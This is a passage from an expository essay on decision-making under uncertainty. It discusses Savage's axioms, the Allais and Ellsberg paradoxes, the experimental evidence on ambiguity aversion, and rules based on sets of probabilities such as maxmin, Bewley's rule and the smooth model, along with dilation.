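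De Finetti concluded from this that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty has no theoretical meaning. In a 1967 book on insurance, which Feduzi, Runde and Zappia translate in part in *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties*, he argued that people can in theory always apply probabilistic reasoning. On his account, an insurer judges each policy as an isolated event, without needing a class of similar cases. Dissimilar policies may even suit the insurer better, because similar ones tend to produce losses at the same time.

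### Savage's conditions

Leonard Savage wanted to avoid the prices and the opponent. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts from a person's preferences between acts and derives her probabilities and utilities together. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* quotes his acknowledgement that the theory "derived mainly from the work of Bruno de Finetti". For Savage, an act is any assignment of consequences to states, like a row of the umbrella table. He put seven conditions on the preferences, and most of the dispute has been about two of them.

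One assumption is that the agent's preferences form a complete ordering. Given any two acts, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Her preferences are also transitive, so if she likes *f* at least as much as *g*, and *g* at least as much as *h*, she likes *f* at least as much as *h*.

The other is the sure-thing principle. Suppose that two acts have the same consequences in every state outside some event E. Then the agent's preference between them depends only on their consequences within E, and replacing the shared consequences outside E with different shared ones would not change it. Savage introduced the idea with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was. Savage thought that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will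 win.

The remaining conditions are more technical. If the agent prefers one consequence to another, she still prefers it given any event that she doesn't treat as impossible. The size of the prize doesn't affect which of two events she would rather bet on. She prefers at least one consequence to another. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into pieces so small that changing either act on any one of them, even to something terrible, would not reverse her preference. If she likes an act at least as much as each consequence that another act could produce, she likes it at least as much as the other act.

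Savage proved that an agent who meets all seven conditions ranks acts as if by expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and so is the utility scale, except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

### From preferences to numbers

The probabilities come from comparing bets. If a minister would rather win a prize on a settlement than win the same prize on war, Savage counts him as thinking a settlement more likely. The condition on prizes ensures that he would have the same preference if the prize were bigger. Suppose both bets also pay if the rival retreats. They still differ only when there is a settlement or a war, so by the sure-thing principle he still prefers the one that includes the settlement. Adding the same exclusive event to both sides therefore does not change which he counts as more likely, as the rules of probability require.

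The minister can turn the ordering into numbers by comparing a bet on war with bets on coin tosses. Suppose he tosses a coin ten times and doesn't care which of the 1,024 possible sequences he bets on. He would rather bet on war than on any 20 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 21 than on war. His credence in war then lies between 20/1,024 and 21/1,024, or between 1.95% and 2.05%. With twenty tosses there are more than a million sequences, and the gap shrinks to about a millionth. The condition about cutting up the states guarantees that he can keep narrowing the gap, and only one number is consistent with every comparison.

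His utilities are measured the same way. Let the rival's retreat be worth 1 and war 0. If he is indifferent between yielding and a gamble with a 99% chance of retreat and a 1% chance of war, yielding is worth 0.99. His credence that standing firm leads to war is about 2%, so standing firm is worth about 0.98, and he yields.

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter proof in 1963 by letting the prizes be lottery tickets with known odds. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, describes their distinction as one between roulette lotteries, whose odds are given, and horse lotteries, whose odds are not. Anscombe and Aumann first measure the agent's utilities from her choices among roulette lotteries, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Her credence in war is then the chance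 on a roulette wheel that makes her indifferent between betting on the wheel and betting on war. The proof needs only a few states, but it assumes that some odds are known, which Savage's did not, and that the agent doesn't mind whether the wheel spins before or after the horse race.

Decision theorists adopted Savage's theory almost immediately. Zappia attributes much of this to Savage's close ties with the Cowles Commission, an economics research group whose members wanted mathematical models based on postulates that, in the economist Tjalling Koopmans's phrase, "seem unobjectionable." This helps explain why few economists examined the postulates closely at the time, though it doesn't show that any of the postulates is wrong.

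### Ranking every pair

Keynes's walker, who sees black clouds and a high barometer, can't say whether rain is more likely than not. Savage's first condition requires her to prefer a bet on rain to a bet on heads, to prefer the bet on heads, or to be indifferent. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the prize for heads should make her prefer that bet. If she still can't decide, she was never indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete.

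Bayesians usually answer that she must either take the umbrella or leave it, and that her choice reveals her ranking. But her choice shows only which option she took. If she chose on a whim, she may do the opposite tomorrow in the same circumstances. Her choices would then fit a complete ordering only if she was indifferent, and the extra dollar has already ruled that out.

A better answer is that gaps in her preferences can leave her worse off. Suppose she holds a $100 bet on heads and can't rank either that bet or a $99 bet on heads against a $100 bet on rain. She has no objection to swapping her ticket for the rain ticket, or to then swapping the rain ticket for the $99 ticket. After both swaps she holds a bet she definitely likes less than the one she started with. If her preferences were a complete ordering, she would have refused one of the swaps.

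She can also avoid this loss by remembering which tickets she gave up and refusing any swap that would leave her with something worse than one of them. This doesn't require her to rank heads against rain, and decision rules that do without completeness use this kind of freedom. The argument shows that someone with incomplete preferences has to consider the whole sequence of her choices, not that she has to complete her preferences. Aumann himself published a version of expected utility without completeness a year before his paper with Anscombe, and called completeness perhaps the most questionable of all the axioms.

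Savage also needed a ranking of far more acts than anyone ever faces. Because an act can attach any consequence to any state, the walker has to rank an act that leaves her soaked if the day is dry and comfortable if it pours. A government in a crisis would have to rank acts that produce the results of a war in states where nobody fights. Bayesians treat these as useful thought experiments, like the coin sequences. That is reasonable for odd bets on familiar events, but it is less clear what settles a preference between acts that nobody could perform. Savage himself thought his theory suited only what he called small worlds.

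### One price for buying and selling

De Finetti's betting arrangement assumes that the person names one number and takes either side of the bet at that price. Gillies illustrates this with a stock-market dealer who is asked what a share is worth without being told whether the customer wants to buy or sell, and so has to give his real opinion. Gillies then admits that actual dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling.

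Suppose an adviser will pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a war, and won't sell one for less than $5. To be consistent, she must pay up to $95 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is peace, and refuse to sell one for less than $99. An opponent who sells her both tickets at her own prices collects $96 and owes her $100. If he buys both from her, he pays $104 and receives $100. He can't make a Dutch book against her, even though she has no single price for the war ticket and won't trade it at prices between $1 and $5. Avoiding a sure loss therefore gives her a lower and an upper limit, much like the limits Keynes allowed for probabilities without numbers. The single number comes from the further premise that she must be willing to buy and sell at the same price.

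One Bayesian reply is that the gap between the buying and selling prices may have nothing to do with credence. A dealer profits from the gap, and anyone offered a bet on war may suspect that the other party knows something. Requiring a single price is meant to remove these motives and reveal the person's opinion. The reply is right about dealers, but it assumes that the person has one precise opinion to reveal, which Keynes denied.

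De Finetti conceded that exact degrees of belief are a fiction, but he defended it as a fruitful one, like the exact lengths in a surveyor's calculation, which do no harm as long as everyone remembers that the result is approximate. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, he was less strict than his reputation in other ways too. In 1962 he and Savage wrote an essay in Italian that discussed probabilities in the form of intervals. Late in life he stopped using bets to measure belief, because he thought betting belonged to the theory of games, and turned to scoring rules. Under the simplest of these, a person states a number *q* and receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If her credence is *p*, she expects the smallest penalty when she states *q* = *p*. This method removes the opponent and his motives, but it still requires her to state one number, so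 even someone without a precise credence will state one.

The Bayesian's best argument is that a government in a crisis can't decline to bet, because it has to either yield or stand firm. That is right, and it means that a government with a wide range of probabilities still needs a policy. But standing firm shows only that the government acted as though the chance of war was below 1%. It would have done the same with a credence of 0.9% or one in a million.

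### The consequence both acts share

The argument for the sure-thing principle is that only one state will be actual. If that state lies outside E, the two acts give the same result and the choice makes no difference. If it lies inside E, the consequences outside E never happen. Either way, the consequences outside E seem irrelevant to the comparison.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised choices that tempt many people to disagree, and Savage discussed a version of them in his book. In Savage's version, a lottery has 100 tickets, and the agent doesn't know which one the organizers will draw.

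| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Act B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Act C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Act D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because both will probably pay nothing and D offers five times as much for nearly the same chance. Together these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so only the first eleven tickets should matter to either choice. On those tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Savage admitted that he was drawn to the same preferences. When he set the choices out by ticket, he changed his mind about C and D, and he regarded this as correcting an error.

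The Bayesian can add that anyone who keeps both preferences will want to reverse one of her choices in the following case. Suppose she learns that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. Both problems then become the same choice between a sure $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Whichever option she now prefers, her preference conflicts with one of her earlier choices. She can avoid reversing it by sticking to her original plan, but then she lets an outcome that she knows can no longer happen affect her choice.

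Her best defence is that a shared consequence can change what the other consequences are like. If she draws ticket 1 under act B, she has thrown away a certain fortune, whereas under D she has just had bad luck. Savage's followers can answer that the description of the consequence should then include the regret, so that the "$0" under B and the "$0" under D are different things and she hasn't violated the principle. But if the description may include every such feeling, no pattern of choice could violate the principle. Bayesians therefore have to say which differences count. That requires a judgment about what a reasonable person may care about, and Savage's conditions don't supply one.

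Besides regret, a dislike of betting on unknown odds is another reason to reject the principle. Daniel Ellsberg showed with his urns in 1961 that people with this dislike violate the principle in a different way, and many of them don't change their minds when someone explains the violation to them.

### What the agent ends up with

An agent who accepts all seven of Savage's conditions has a prior that fits her choices, including her choices about crises without precedent. Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to the form of her decisions. The result is strong because Savage assumed no record of past events, no symmetry and no objective probability.

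For the same reason, the prior need not have any basis. A minister who is sure, because of the rival leader's horoscope, that there will be no war can satisfy every condition. So can both the adviser who puts the probability at 0.5% and the one who puts it at 2%, though they recommend opposite policies. Ramsey and de Finetti rejected Keynes's idea that the evidence makes one of them right. Neither Savage nor de Finetti thought all opinions were equally sensible, but criticizing a coherent opinion requires standards other than coherence.

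Two coherent agents don't have to share a prior either, which both weakens and supports Knight's position. Feduzi and colleagues explain that for subjectivists disagreement should make insurance easier, because people with different probabilities are glad to bet with each other. But *De Finetti on Uncertainty* reports that de Finetti acknowledged that the distinction between risk and uncertainty is relevant when people sensibly disagree about how likely an event is. That is close to what Knight needed, because it leaves room for uncertainty even if each person has a precise credence.

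The claim that only one probability fits also depends on assuming that each consequence is worth the same to the agent in every state. Suppose a woman will pay at most $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a war. Her credence in war seems to be 10%. But if she thinks a dollar will be worth only half as much to her in wartime, that price matches a credence of about 18%. Her choices among money bets can't distinguish the two cases, because they would be the same in both. Savage gets 10% by stipulating that money is worth the same to her in war and peace.

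Finally, the agent need not consult her prior or know that she has one. On the usual reading of the theory, she behaves "as if" she had assigned a probability to every event. A government that follows habit or copies its allies might happen to satisfy the conditions and have a prior in this sense. But such a prior summarizes preferences, so by itself it can't help a minister who hasn't yet formed his. The Bayesian reply is that he should start with comparisons he finds easy, such as whether to bet on war or on 20 of the 1,024 coin sequences, and use the resulting credence to choose between yielding and standing firm. That works only if those comparisons are easier for him, and someone who has no idea whether war is more likely than the 20 sequences will find the bet as hard as the original choice.

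## Ellsberg's urns and the preference for known odds

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought that Savage's conditions had finally made Knight's distinction testable. If a person's bets on certain events break the conditions, and she stands by those bets on reflection, nobody can infer her probabilities for those events from her choices. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described two problems with coloured balls in which many of the people Ellsberg asked broke the conditions and stood by their choices.

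### Two urns

Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion that the chooser doesn't know. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. She bets on the colour of one ball drawn from an urn and wins $100 if she is right. Within each urn, most people don't mind which colour they bet on. But most would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and the same is true of black.

Let *p* be such a person's credence that a ball from Urn I is red. Her first preference means that *p* is less than one half. Her second means that 1 − *p* is less than one half, so *p* would also have to be more than one half, which is impossible.

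Someone with a credence of one half in every colour would be indifferent between the urns, and might pick Urn II each time because she has to pick something. Ellsberg found that this doesn't explain the answers, because many people still preferred Urn II when he cut its red balls to 49, although they were indifferent between the two colours in Urn I. After drawing a sample of two or four balls from Urn I that turned out evenly split, they would pay somewhat more to bet on that urn, but still much less than for Urn II.

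These answers contradict Knight's concession that a bettor who knew nothing about the odds would have to treat the chances as equal. Ellsberg remarked that if Knight had been right about this, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty would have made little difference to how people act.

### Three colours

The second problem uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chooser compares act I with act II, and then act III with act IV.

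| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Act II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Act III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Act IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Suppose that such a person has credences *r*, *b* and *y* in red, black and yellow, and that $100 has a utility of 1 for her and $0 a utility of 0. The four acts then have expected utilities of *r*, *b*, *r* + *y* and *b* + *y*.

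1. She prefers I to II, so *r* > *b*.
2. She prefers IV to III, so *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*.
3. Subtracting *y* from both sides of the second line gives *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first.

The contradiction doesn't depend on how much she values money, because every act pays either $100 or nothing. Risk aversion therefore can't explain her choices.

She breaks the sure-thing principle, which says that a payment both acts share can't matter to the choice between them. Acts I and II pay the same as each other if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. The two pairs differ only in that yellow pays nothing in the first and $100 in the second. The principle therefore requires anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV. By imagining the balls marked with their urn's number and poured together, Ellsberg showed that the two-urn choices break either this principle or the requirement of a complete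 and transitive ordering.

People who make these choices usually explain that they know the odds of I and IV. Act I wins one time in three and act IV two times in three, however many balls are black. Act II's chance of winning could be anywhere from zero to two in three, and act III's anywhere from one in three to certain.

### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, a Harvard statistician who sided with Savage, felt drawn to the same choices. He took this as a sign that people need to be taught to handle uncertainty, and he offered a simple demonstration of what they were overlooking.

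If the chooser may pick which colour to bet on in Urn I, she can toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If a share *s* of the balls is red, her chance of winning is ½*s* + ½(1 − *s*), which is one half whatever *s* is. Urn II offers the same chance, so she has no reason to pay extra to bet on it.

The coin also reveals a problem with the three-colour choices. One plan gives her act I on heads and act IV on tails, and another gives her act II on heads and act III on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she prefers the act the first plan gives her. Yet whichever ball is drawn, each plan pays $100 on exactly one side of the coin, so both plans give her the same even chance of winning $100.

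This is the hardest argument for her to answer, but she doesn't have to give in. She can say that she is indifferent between the plans before the toss and prefers the first after it, because once the coin has landed heads, the second plan is just a bet on black at unknown odds. She rejects the step from "better on heads and better on tails" to "better", which is the sure-thing principle applied to a coin. The principle may be more convincing there, since nothing about the coin is unknown, but someone who has already rejected it for the urn doesn't contradict herself by rejecting it again.

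The simpler version of the hedge has limits too. Ellsberg never let people choose both a colour and an urn, and never told them in advance which bets were coming. He noted that they might have tossed coins if he had. The hedge works only if two opposite bets are on offer. The government in the crisis has only one, since standing firm benefits it if the rival backs down, but no available policy benefits it if the rival fights.

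### Ellsberg's defence and Savage's choices

Ellsberg argued that people judge how good their information is as well as what it suggests. Ambiguity, in his sense, is high when people think their information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. He imagined a follower of Savage objecting that someone who avoids ambiguous bets counts the worst possibilities twice, since her best estimate already allows for them. She answers that she would rely on that estimate if they were betting pennies, but with more at stake she also wants to know how badly she could do if it is wrong. Ellsberg turned this answer into a rule that combines the best estimate with the worst reasonable one, an early rule similar to those in the next section.

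The complaint is fair if her estimate contains everything she knows, including how little that is. Her reply depends on some of her ignorance remaining outside the estimate, and the urn problems don't show who is right about that. Ellsberg claimed less than people often say he did. He admitted that talks with the economist Thomas Schelling had given him doubts about the reasoning, but he refused to call the choices irrational, partly because he made them himself.

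Experts were divided. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson either followed the axioms or said they would, while Jacob Marschak cheerfully violated them. Ellsberg reported that Savage was among those who reconsidered their answers in light of the axioms and kept their original choices. He also said he had been reluctant to test Savage again.

Savage, who had reversed his own choices in Allais's lottery, never denied this, even privately. When de Finetti asked him about it in March 1962, he replied that Ellsberg was intelligent but blind to parts of the problem, and that there might be a grain of truth in what he was trying to say. Two months later he told William Fellner, a Yale economist with a similar criticism, that Ellsberg's ideas did not improve on Savage's book as an account of how people ought to choose. But in 1963 he wrote to Fellner that the book's assumptions did not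 fully satisfy him. He said they were almost the best he knew how to propose, and that he hoped he would recognize a better mathematical system if someone produced one.

Savage had also told de Finetti in 1961 that he could give only a very vague probability to some serious events, such as total war in the near future. His theorem implies that any government that meets his conditions has a precise credence in war, but he couldn't supply one himself.

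### Adding a second decision

The 1961 problems involve a single choice. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), published in revised form as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein asked what happens when another choice follows. They called a choice rational if the person doesn't regret it after hearing its implications explained, and thought the Ellsberg choices would fail this test.

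In a version of their main example that uses Ellsberg's colours, the chooser may pay a fee before the draw to win $100 instead of nothing if the ball is yellow. Someone then draws a ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on red or black to win $100. If she hasn't paid the fee, she is in effect choosing between acts I and II, so she plans to bet on red. If she has paid, she is choosing between III and IV, so she plans to bet on black. When she bets, any fee is already spent and she knows the ball isn't yellow, but if she follows her plan, her bet still depends on whether she paid.

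She could drop the plan and consider only what may still happen. Suppose she judges a bet by the lowest chance of winning that her information allows, which is one rule that fits the Ellsberg choices. Once she knows the ball isn't yellow, red has at least a one in three chance, while black could have none. So she bets on red, even if she had planned to bet on black.

Now suppose that yellow pays $100 without a fee, and that she can choose whether to learn if the ball is yellow before she bets. If she doesn't learn this, she bets on black and has a two in three chance of winning overall. If she does, she knows she will switch to red, and her overall chance could be as low as one in three. She therefore turns down free information, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought most economists would find absurd.

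Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but disputes that the chooser should be embarrassed by them. She would happily learn whether the ball is yellow if she could first commit to betting on black. She objects to losing that commitment, and she weighs the loss against the value of the information. A theorist might want to allow every attitude to unknown odds, to have people consider only what can still happen, and to have them carry out their plans. Siniscalchi points out that any two of these are compatible, but all three aren't. If the chooser has thought this through and still isn't embarrassed by her preferences, they pass her critics' own test.

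He is right that she isn't confused. But if hearing the colour were compulsory, she would pay to avoid it, and an expected-utility maximizer would not. A government with the same preferences might refuse an intelligence report because it expected the report to change its mind. This doesn't make its preferences irrational, but it does give the government a good reason to find ways to commit to a plan before it reads anything.

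Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offered an explanation of the choices that needs no new theory. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more or can change the odds. A stranger might offer a bet on red because the urn holds few red balls, or on black because it holds few black ones. A Bayesian can therefore think that each colour has less than an even chance *when someone offers a bet on it*. These two judgments are consistent because they rest on different evidence. On this account, people in the experiments follow a habit that is sensible in ordinary life but doesn't apply in the laboratory.

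Experimenters can make sure that nobody sets an urn's contents against the participant. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,486 decisions in which people, mostly students, said how much they would stake on various urns. It provides the data for others to analyse and does not test a theory of behaviour. A member of the team filled the unknown part of each urn at random, without knowing what anybody had chosen. Even then, a participant who distrusts the experimenter may choose as if someone had rigged the urn.

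### How common the preference is

Ellsberg gave no counts and described his results as coming from "absolutely nonexperimental conditions." Later experiments with prizes at moderate odds have generally confirmed that most people prefer known odds, though a substantial minority usually don't.

The preference for known odds is stronger when the known chance of winning is moderate or high. When that chance is small, many people prefer the unknown urn, perhaps because it might hold far more winning balls than the known one. Some studies also find that people facing a loss prefer unknown odds.

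The preference for known odds also depends on how competent people feel. In a 1991 paper, the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky let people bet either on their own judgments or on a lottery that they considered equally likely to win. People who knew about politics but not football tended to prefer their political judgments to the lottery, and the lottery to their football judgments. Their political judgments had no known odds either, so a general dislike of unknown odds can't explain this. Craig Fox and Tversky later found that much of the gap between the two urns disappeared when different people priced each urn, so that nobody compared them. A minister rarely has a bet with known odds for comparison, which is a reason for caution in applying the laboratory results to him.

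In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested whole theories against many choices by each person. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 154 subjects divided money among three assets, each paying out in a different one of three states. Subjects knew that the second state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two. Prices changed from round to round. A subject could avoid the unknown odds by buying equal amounts of the first and third assets, much as one can by tossing Raiffa's coin.

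Ellsberg's pattern can appear in these purchases too. Suppose that in one round the first asset is cheaper than the second, but the subject still buys more of the second. A single prior can explain this only if the first state has a probability below one third. If she also buys more of the second asset than the third when the third is cheaper, the third state must have a probability below one third as well. But the two probabilities must add up to two thirds, so no single prior can explain both choices.

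People make mistakes over many rounds, so Dembo and colleagues gave each subject a score for each theory. A score of 0.9 means the theory fits a subject's choices if we assume she wasted up to a tenth of her budget.

| Theory | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities for the three states | 28.6% |
| The same probabilities, without requiring expected utility | 44.8% |
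| A rule that gives extra weight to the worse or the better of the unknown states | 39.6% |
| The broadest class, which treats the two unknown states alike and respects the known odds | 68.2% |

The last three theories include expected utility as a special case, so they had to do at least as well. More importantly, subjects' scores for expected utility were strikingly similar to those in a companion experiment, where subjects knew that all three probabilities were one third. Unknown odds didn't make people less consistent with expected utility overall. But with unknown odds, rival theories explained a good deal more than expected utility by dropping the single prior, while with known odds they could explain little that it missed.

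The subjects also differed. The rule that weights the unknown states was the better fit for 42.9% of them, and equal probabilities without expected utility was the better fit for 44.8%. The aversion to unknown odds was mild on average. Dembo and colleagues conclude that no single theory describes everyone. Their results don't show who is choosing well, but it would be a mistake to treat either Ellsberg's choices or Savage's axioms as the normal way people behave.

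### What an urn leaves out

The chooser in these experiments knows every colour that could be drawn. She lacks only the proportions, and even those are limited, since the probability of black can't exceed two thirds. By contrast, a government in its first crisis with a rival may not be able to list everything the rival could do. It may have considered retreat and war but missed a blockade or an attack on an ally.

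The urn was also filled before she chose, so betting on red doesn't make red any rarer. But when a government stands firm, its rival sees this and responds, so the probability of war depends on the government's own policy. Ellsberg listed "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent" among the things likely to be ambiguous, next to the results of research and the performance of a new president. There is little evidence about what an unfamiliar opponent will do, and the opponent is also trying to win. Ellsberg's urns test only how people respond to the lack of evidence. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right that the preference for known odds is a habit learned from dealing with opponents, then following it could be sensible in the crisis even if it is a mistake with the urn.

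## Choosing with a set of probabilities

Ellsberg's choosers could say what they disliked about unknown odds, but that didn't give them a rule for making decisions. Economists and philosophers have since proposed several rules, most of which replace the single prior with a set of probability distributions that a person holds at once, preferring none to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens the set to a committee whose members each have complete Bayesian opinions and update them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives.

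The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would have a set of probabilities instead of a single one, but his *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) gives a good example of the appeal of such sets. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? You have no statistics on such bags and no symmetries to use. An answer of 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%, and you may want to say only that the probability is between 10% and 80%. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence."

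Many Bayesians think the range reflects people's limited insight into their own credences, which they can therefore state only roughly. A palaeontologist won't name the year in which a particular tyrannosaur died, but if her life depended on it, she would choose a year near the middle of her estimate. On this view, people should average over the candidate credences when they have to act. Isaac Levi, one of the first philosophers to defend sets of probabilities, thought that someone with perfect insight into her own mind might still have no precise credence. The rules below depend on Levi's reading, because no single precise credence could justify both of an Ellsberg chooser's choices.

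### One decision, four rules

Knight's manufacturer is deciding whether to extend his works. Suppose that extending has a utility of 100 if it pays and 0 if it doesn't, and that not extending has a utility of 40. He thinks his evidence supports any probability from 0.2 to 0.7 that the extension will pay, so its expected utility is anywhere from 20 to 70. A Bayesian would extend if his credence that it will pay was above 0.4. In the formulas below, C is the manufacturer's set of probability distributions, *p* is any distribution in it, and E*ₚ*(*f*) is the expected utility of act *f* under *p*.

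The worst-case rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived from conditions on preferences, values an act at its lowest expected utility:

V(*f*) = the minimum of E*ₚ*(*f*) over all *p* in C.

Extending is worth 20 and leaving the works alone is worth 40, so he leaves them alone.

A weighted rule also takes the best case into account. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed an early version in 1951. If α is the weight on the worst case, then

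V(*f*) = α × minimum E*ₚ*(*f*) + (1 − α) × maximum E*ₚ*(*f*).

Extending is worth 70 − 50α, so the manufacturer extends if α is below 0.6. Setting α to 1 gives the worst-case rule.

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, gives the status quo a special place. The manufacturer moves from his present course *s* to a new act *f* only if

E*ₚ*(*f*) > E*ₚ*(*s*) for every *p* in C.

If the probability is 0.2, extending is worth only 20, so he does not start. But if he had already started building, he would continue, because at 0.7 the extension is worth 70. Two manufacturers with the same evidence and tastes can therefore act differently because one of them happened to start.

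Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the manufacturer have credences, which they call μ, about which probability is the right one. They also apply an increasing function φ to each expected utility before averaging:

V(*f*) = the sum, over all *p*, of μ(*p*) × φ(E*ₚ*(*f*)).

If φ is a straight line, he is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ flattens as it rises, he dislikes acts whose value depends heavily on which probability is right. Suppose he gives the probabilities 0.2 and 0.7 a credence of one half each. If φ is the square root, extending is worth as much to him as a sure 41.2, and he extends. If φ is the logarithm, extending is worth only a sure 37.4, and he doesn't.

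| Rule | Value of extending (leaving alone = 40) | What he does | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, credence 0.45 | 45 | Extends | None |
| Worst-case | 20 | Leaves the works alone | Sure-thing principle |
| Weighted, α = 0.5 | 45 | Extends | Sure-thing principle |
| Bewley | Anywhere from 20 to 70 | Whatever he was doing already | Complete ordering |
| Smooth, φ = square root | 41.2 | Extends | Sure-thing principle |

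### What each rule gives up

Gilboa and Schmeidler worked with Anscombe and Aumann's roulette lotteries, where the counterpart of the sure-thing principle is called independence. Under independence, if you prefer *f* to *g*, you should also prefer a coin toss between *f* and some third act to a coin toss between *g* and that same act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same result in every state. They also assume that a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Tossing Raiffa's coin to choose between red and black makes such a mixture, turning two bets at unknown odds into an even chance. Raiffa thought this showed that the unknown urn was as good as the known one, but in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory it is only a reason to toss the coin.

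The three-colour urn shows why the full condition fails. Adding a payment on yellow raises the worst-case chance of winning a bet on black from zero to two thirds, but leaves that of a bet on red at one third. The same payment removes the uncertainty from the bet on black and adds uncertainty to the bet on red.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive a set of probabilities from these conditions, much as Savage derived a single prior. They prove that the set is unique if it must include every weighted average of its members. Like Savage's prior, the set summarizes preferences, so a worst-case chooser who relies on horoscopes can still satisfy every condition.

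The weighted rule also breaks the sure-thing principle, but it allows a person with a low enough α to prefer unknown odds, as many experimental subjects do when the chance of winning is small.

Bewley keeps independence and gives up the complete ordering. A payment that two acts share adds the same amount to both under each distribution, so it can't affect whether one act is better under every distribution. In Ellsberg's example, the probability of red is one third and that of black is anywhere from zero to two thirds, so the chooser can't rank a bet on red against a bet on black. Adding a payment on yellow to both bets doesn't change this. Bewley's rule therefore allows her to choose as Ellsberg's subjects did but doesn't recommend it.

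The smooth rule ranks every pair of acts, but it violates the sure-thing principle because φ is curved. Klibanoff and colleagues wanted to separate how uncertain a person is, which depends on μ, from how much she dislikes uncertainty, which depends on φ. The worst-case rule does not separate them, so a manufacturer who sets a low value on the extension could have poor evidence or a strong dislike of uncertainty. Klibanoff and colleagues show that the smooth rule approaches the worst-case rule as this dislike grows without limit.

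Their rule also lets people adjust their holdings gradually as the price changes. If the manufacturer could trade shares in a $100 ticket on the extension, under the worst-case rule he would buy only below $20 a ticket, sell only above $70, and do nothing in between. Under the smooth rule, with a μ that averages 0.45, he would buy at least a small share at any price below $45. But the smooth rule requires someone who can't give the extension a probability to give probabilities to its possible probabilities, and it is hard to see what evidence would supply those.

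### A coin toss that widens a belief

Suppose the manufacturer holds a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin "matches" his extension, meaning that the coin lands heads and the extension pays, or the coin lands tails and it doesn't. Before the toss, his credence in a match is exactly one half, since every *p* in the set gives ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½. If the coin lands heads, the ticket pays only if the extension does, so his credence in a match becomes anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. If it lands tails, the range is 0.3 to 0.8. He therefore knows before the toss that seeing the result will turn his precise credence into a wide range.

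Statisticians call this dilation. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, credits the first detailed formal study of it to Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman in 1993. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used a more striking example to turn it into a well-known objection to imprecise credences. You have no idea whether some claim is true, but a friend knows. She paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. She tosses the coin and it lands with the claim showing, so it landed heads if and only if the claim is true. If your credence in the claim covers everything from 0 to 1, your credence that the coin landed heads now does too. The same would have happened if the denial had been showing. White argues that if you know what you will rationally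 believe after the toss, you should believe it already, so it can't be rational to start at one half and end with the whole range.

Joyce defended dilation in a paper of the same year. The manufacturer's credence of one half rested entirely on the coin being fair. Once he sees heads, whether the coin matches depends only on whether the extension will pay, and he knows as little about that as before. The ranges also leave out part of his belief. The committee member whose credence in a match falls to 0.2 on heads would raise it to 0.8 on tails, and every member's two possible credences likewise average one half. This account of what he believes is convincing, and White's argument is strong only if the range is all there is to the belief.

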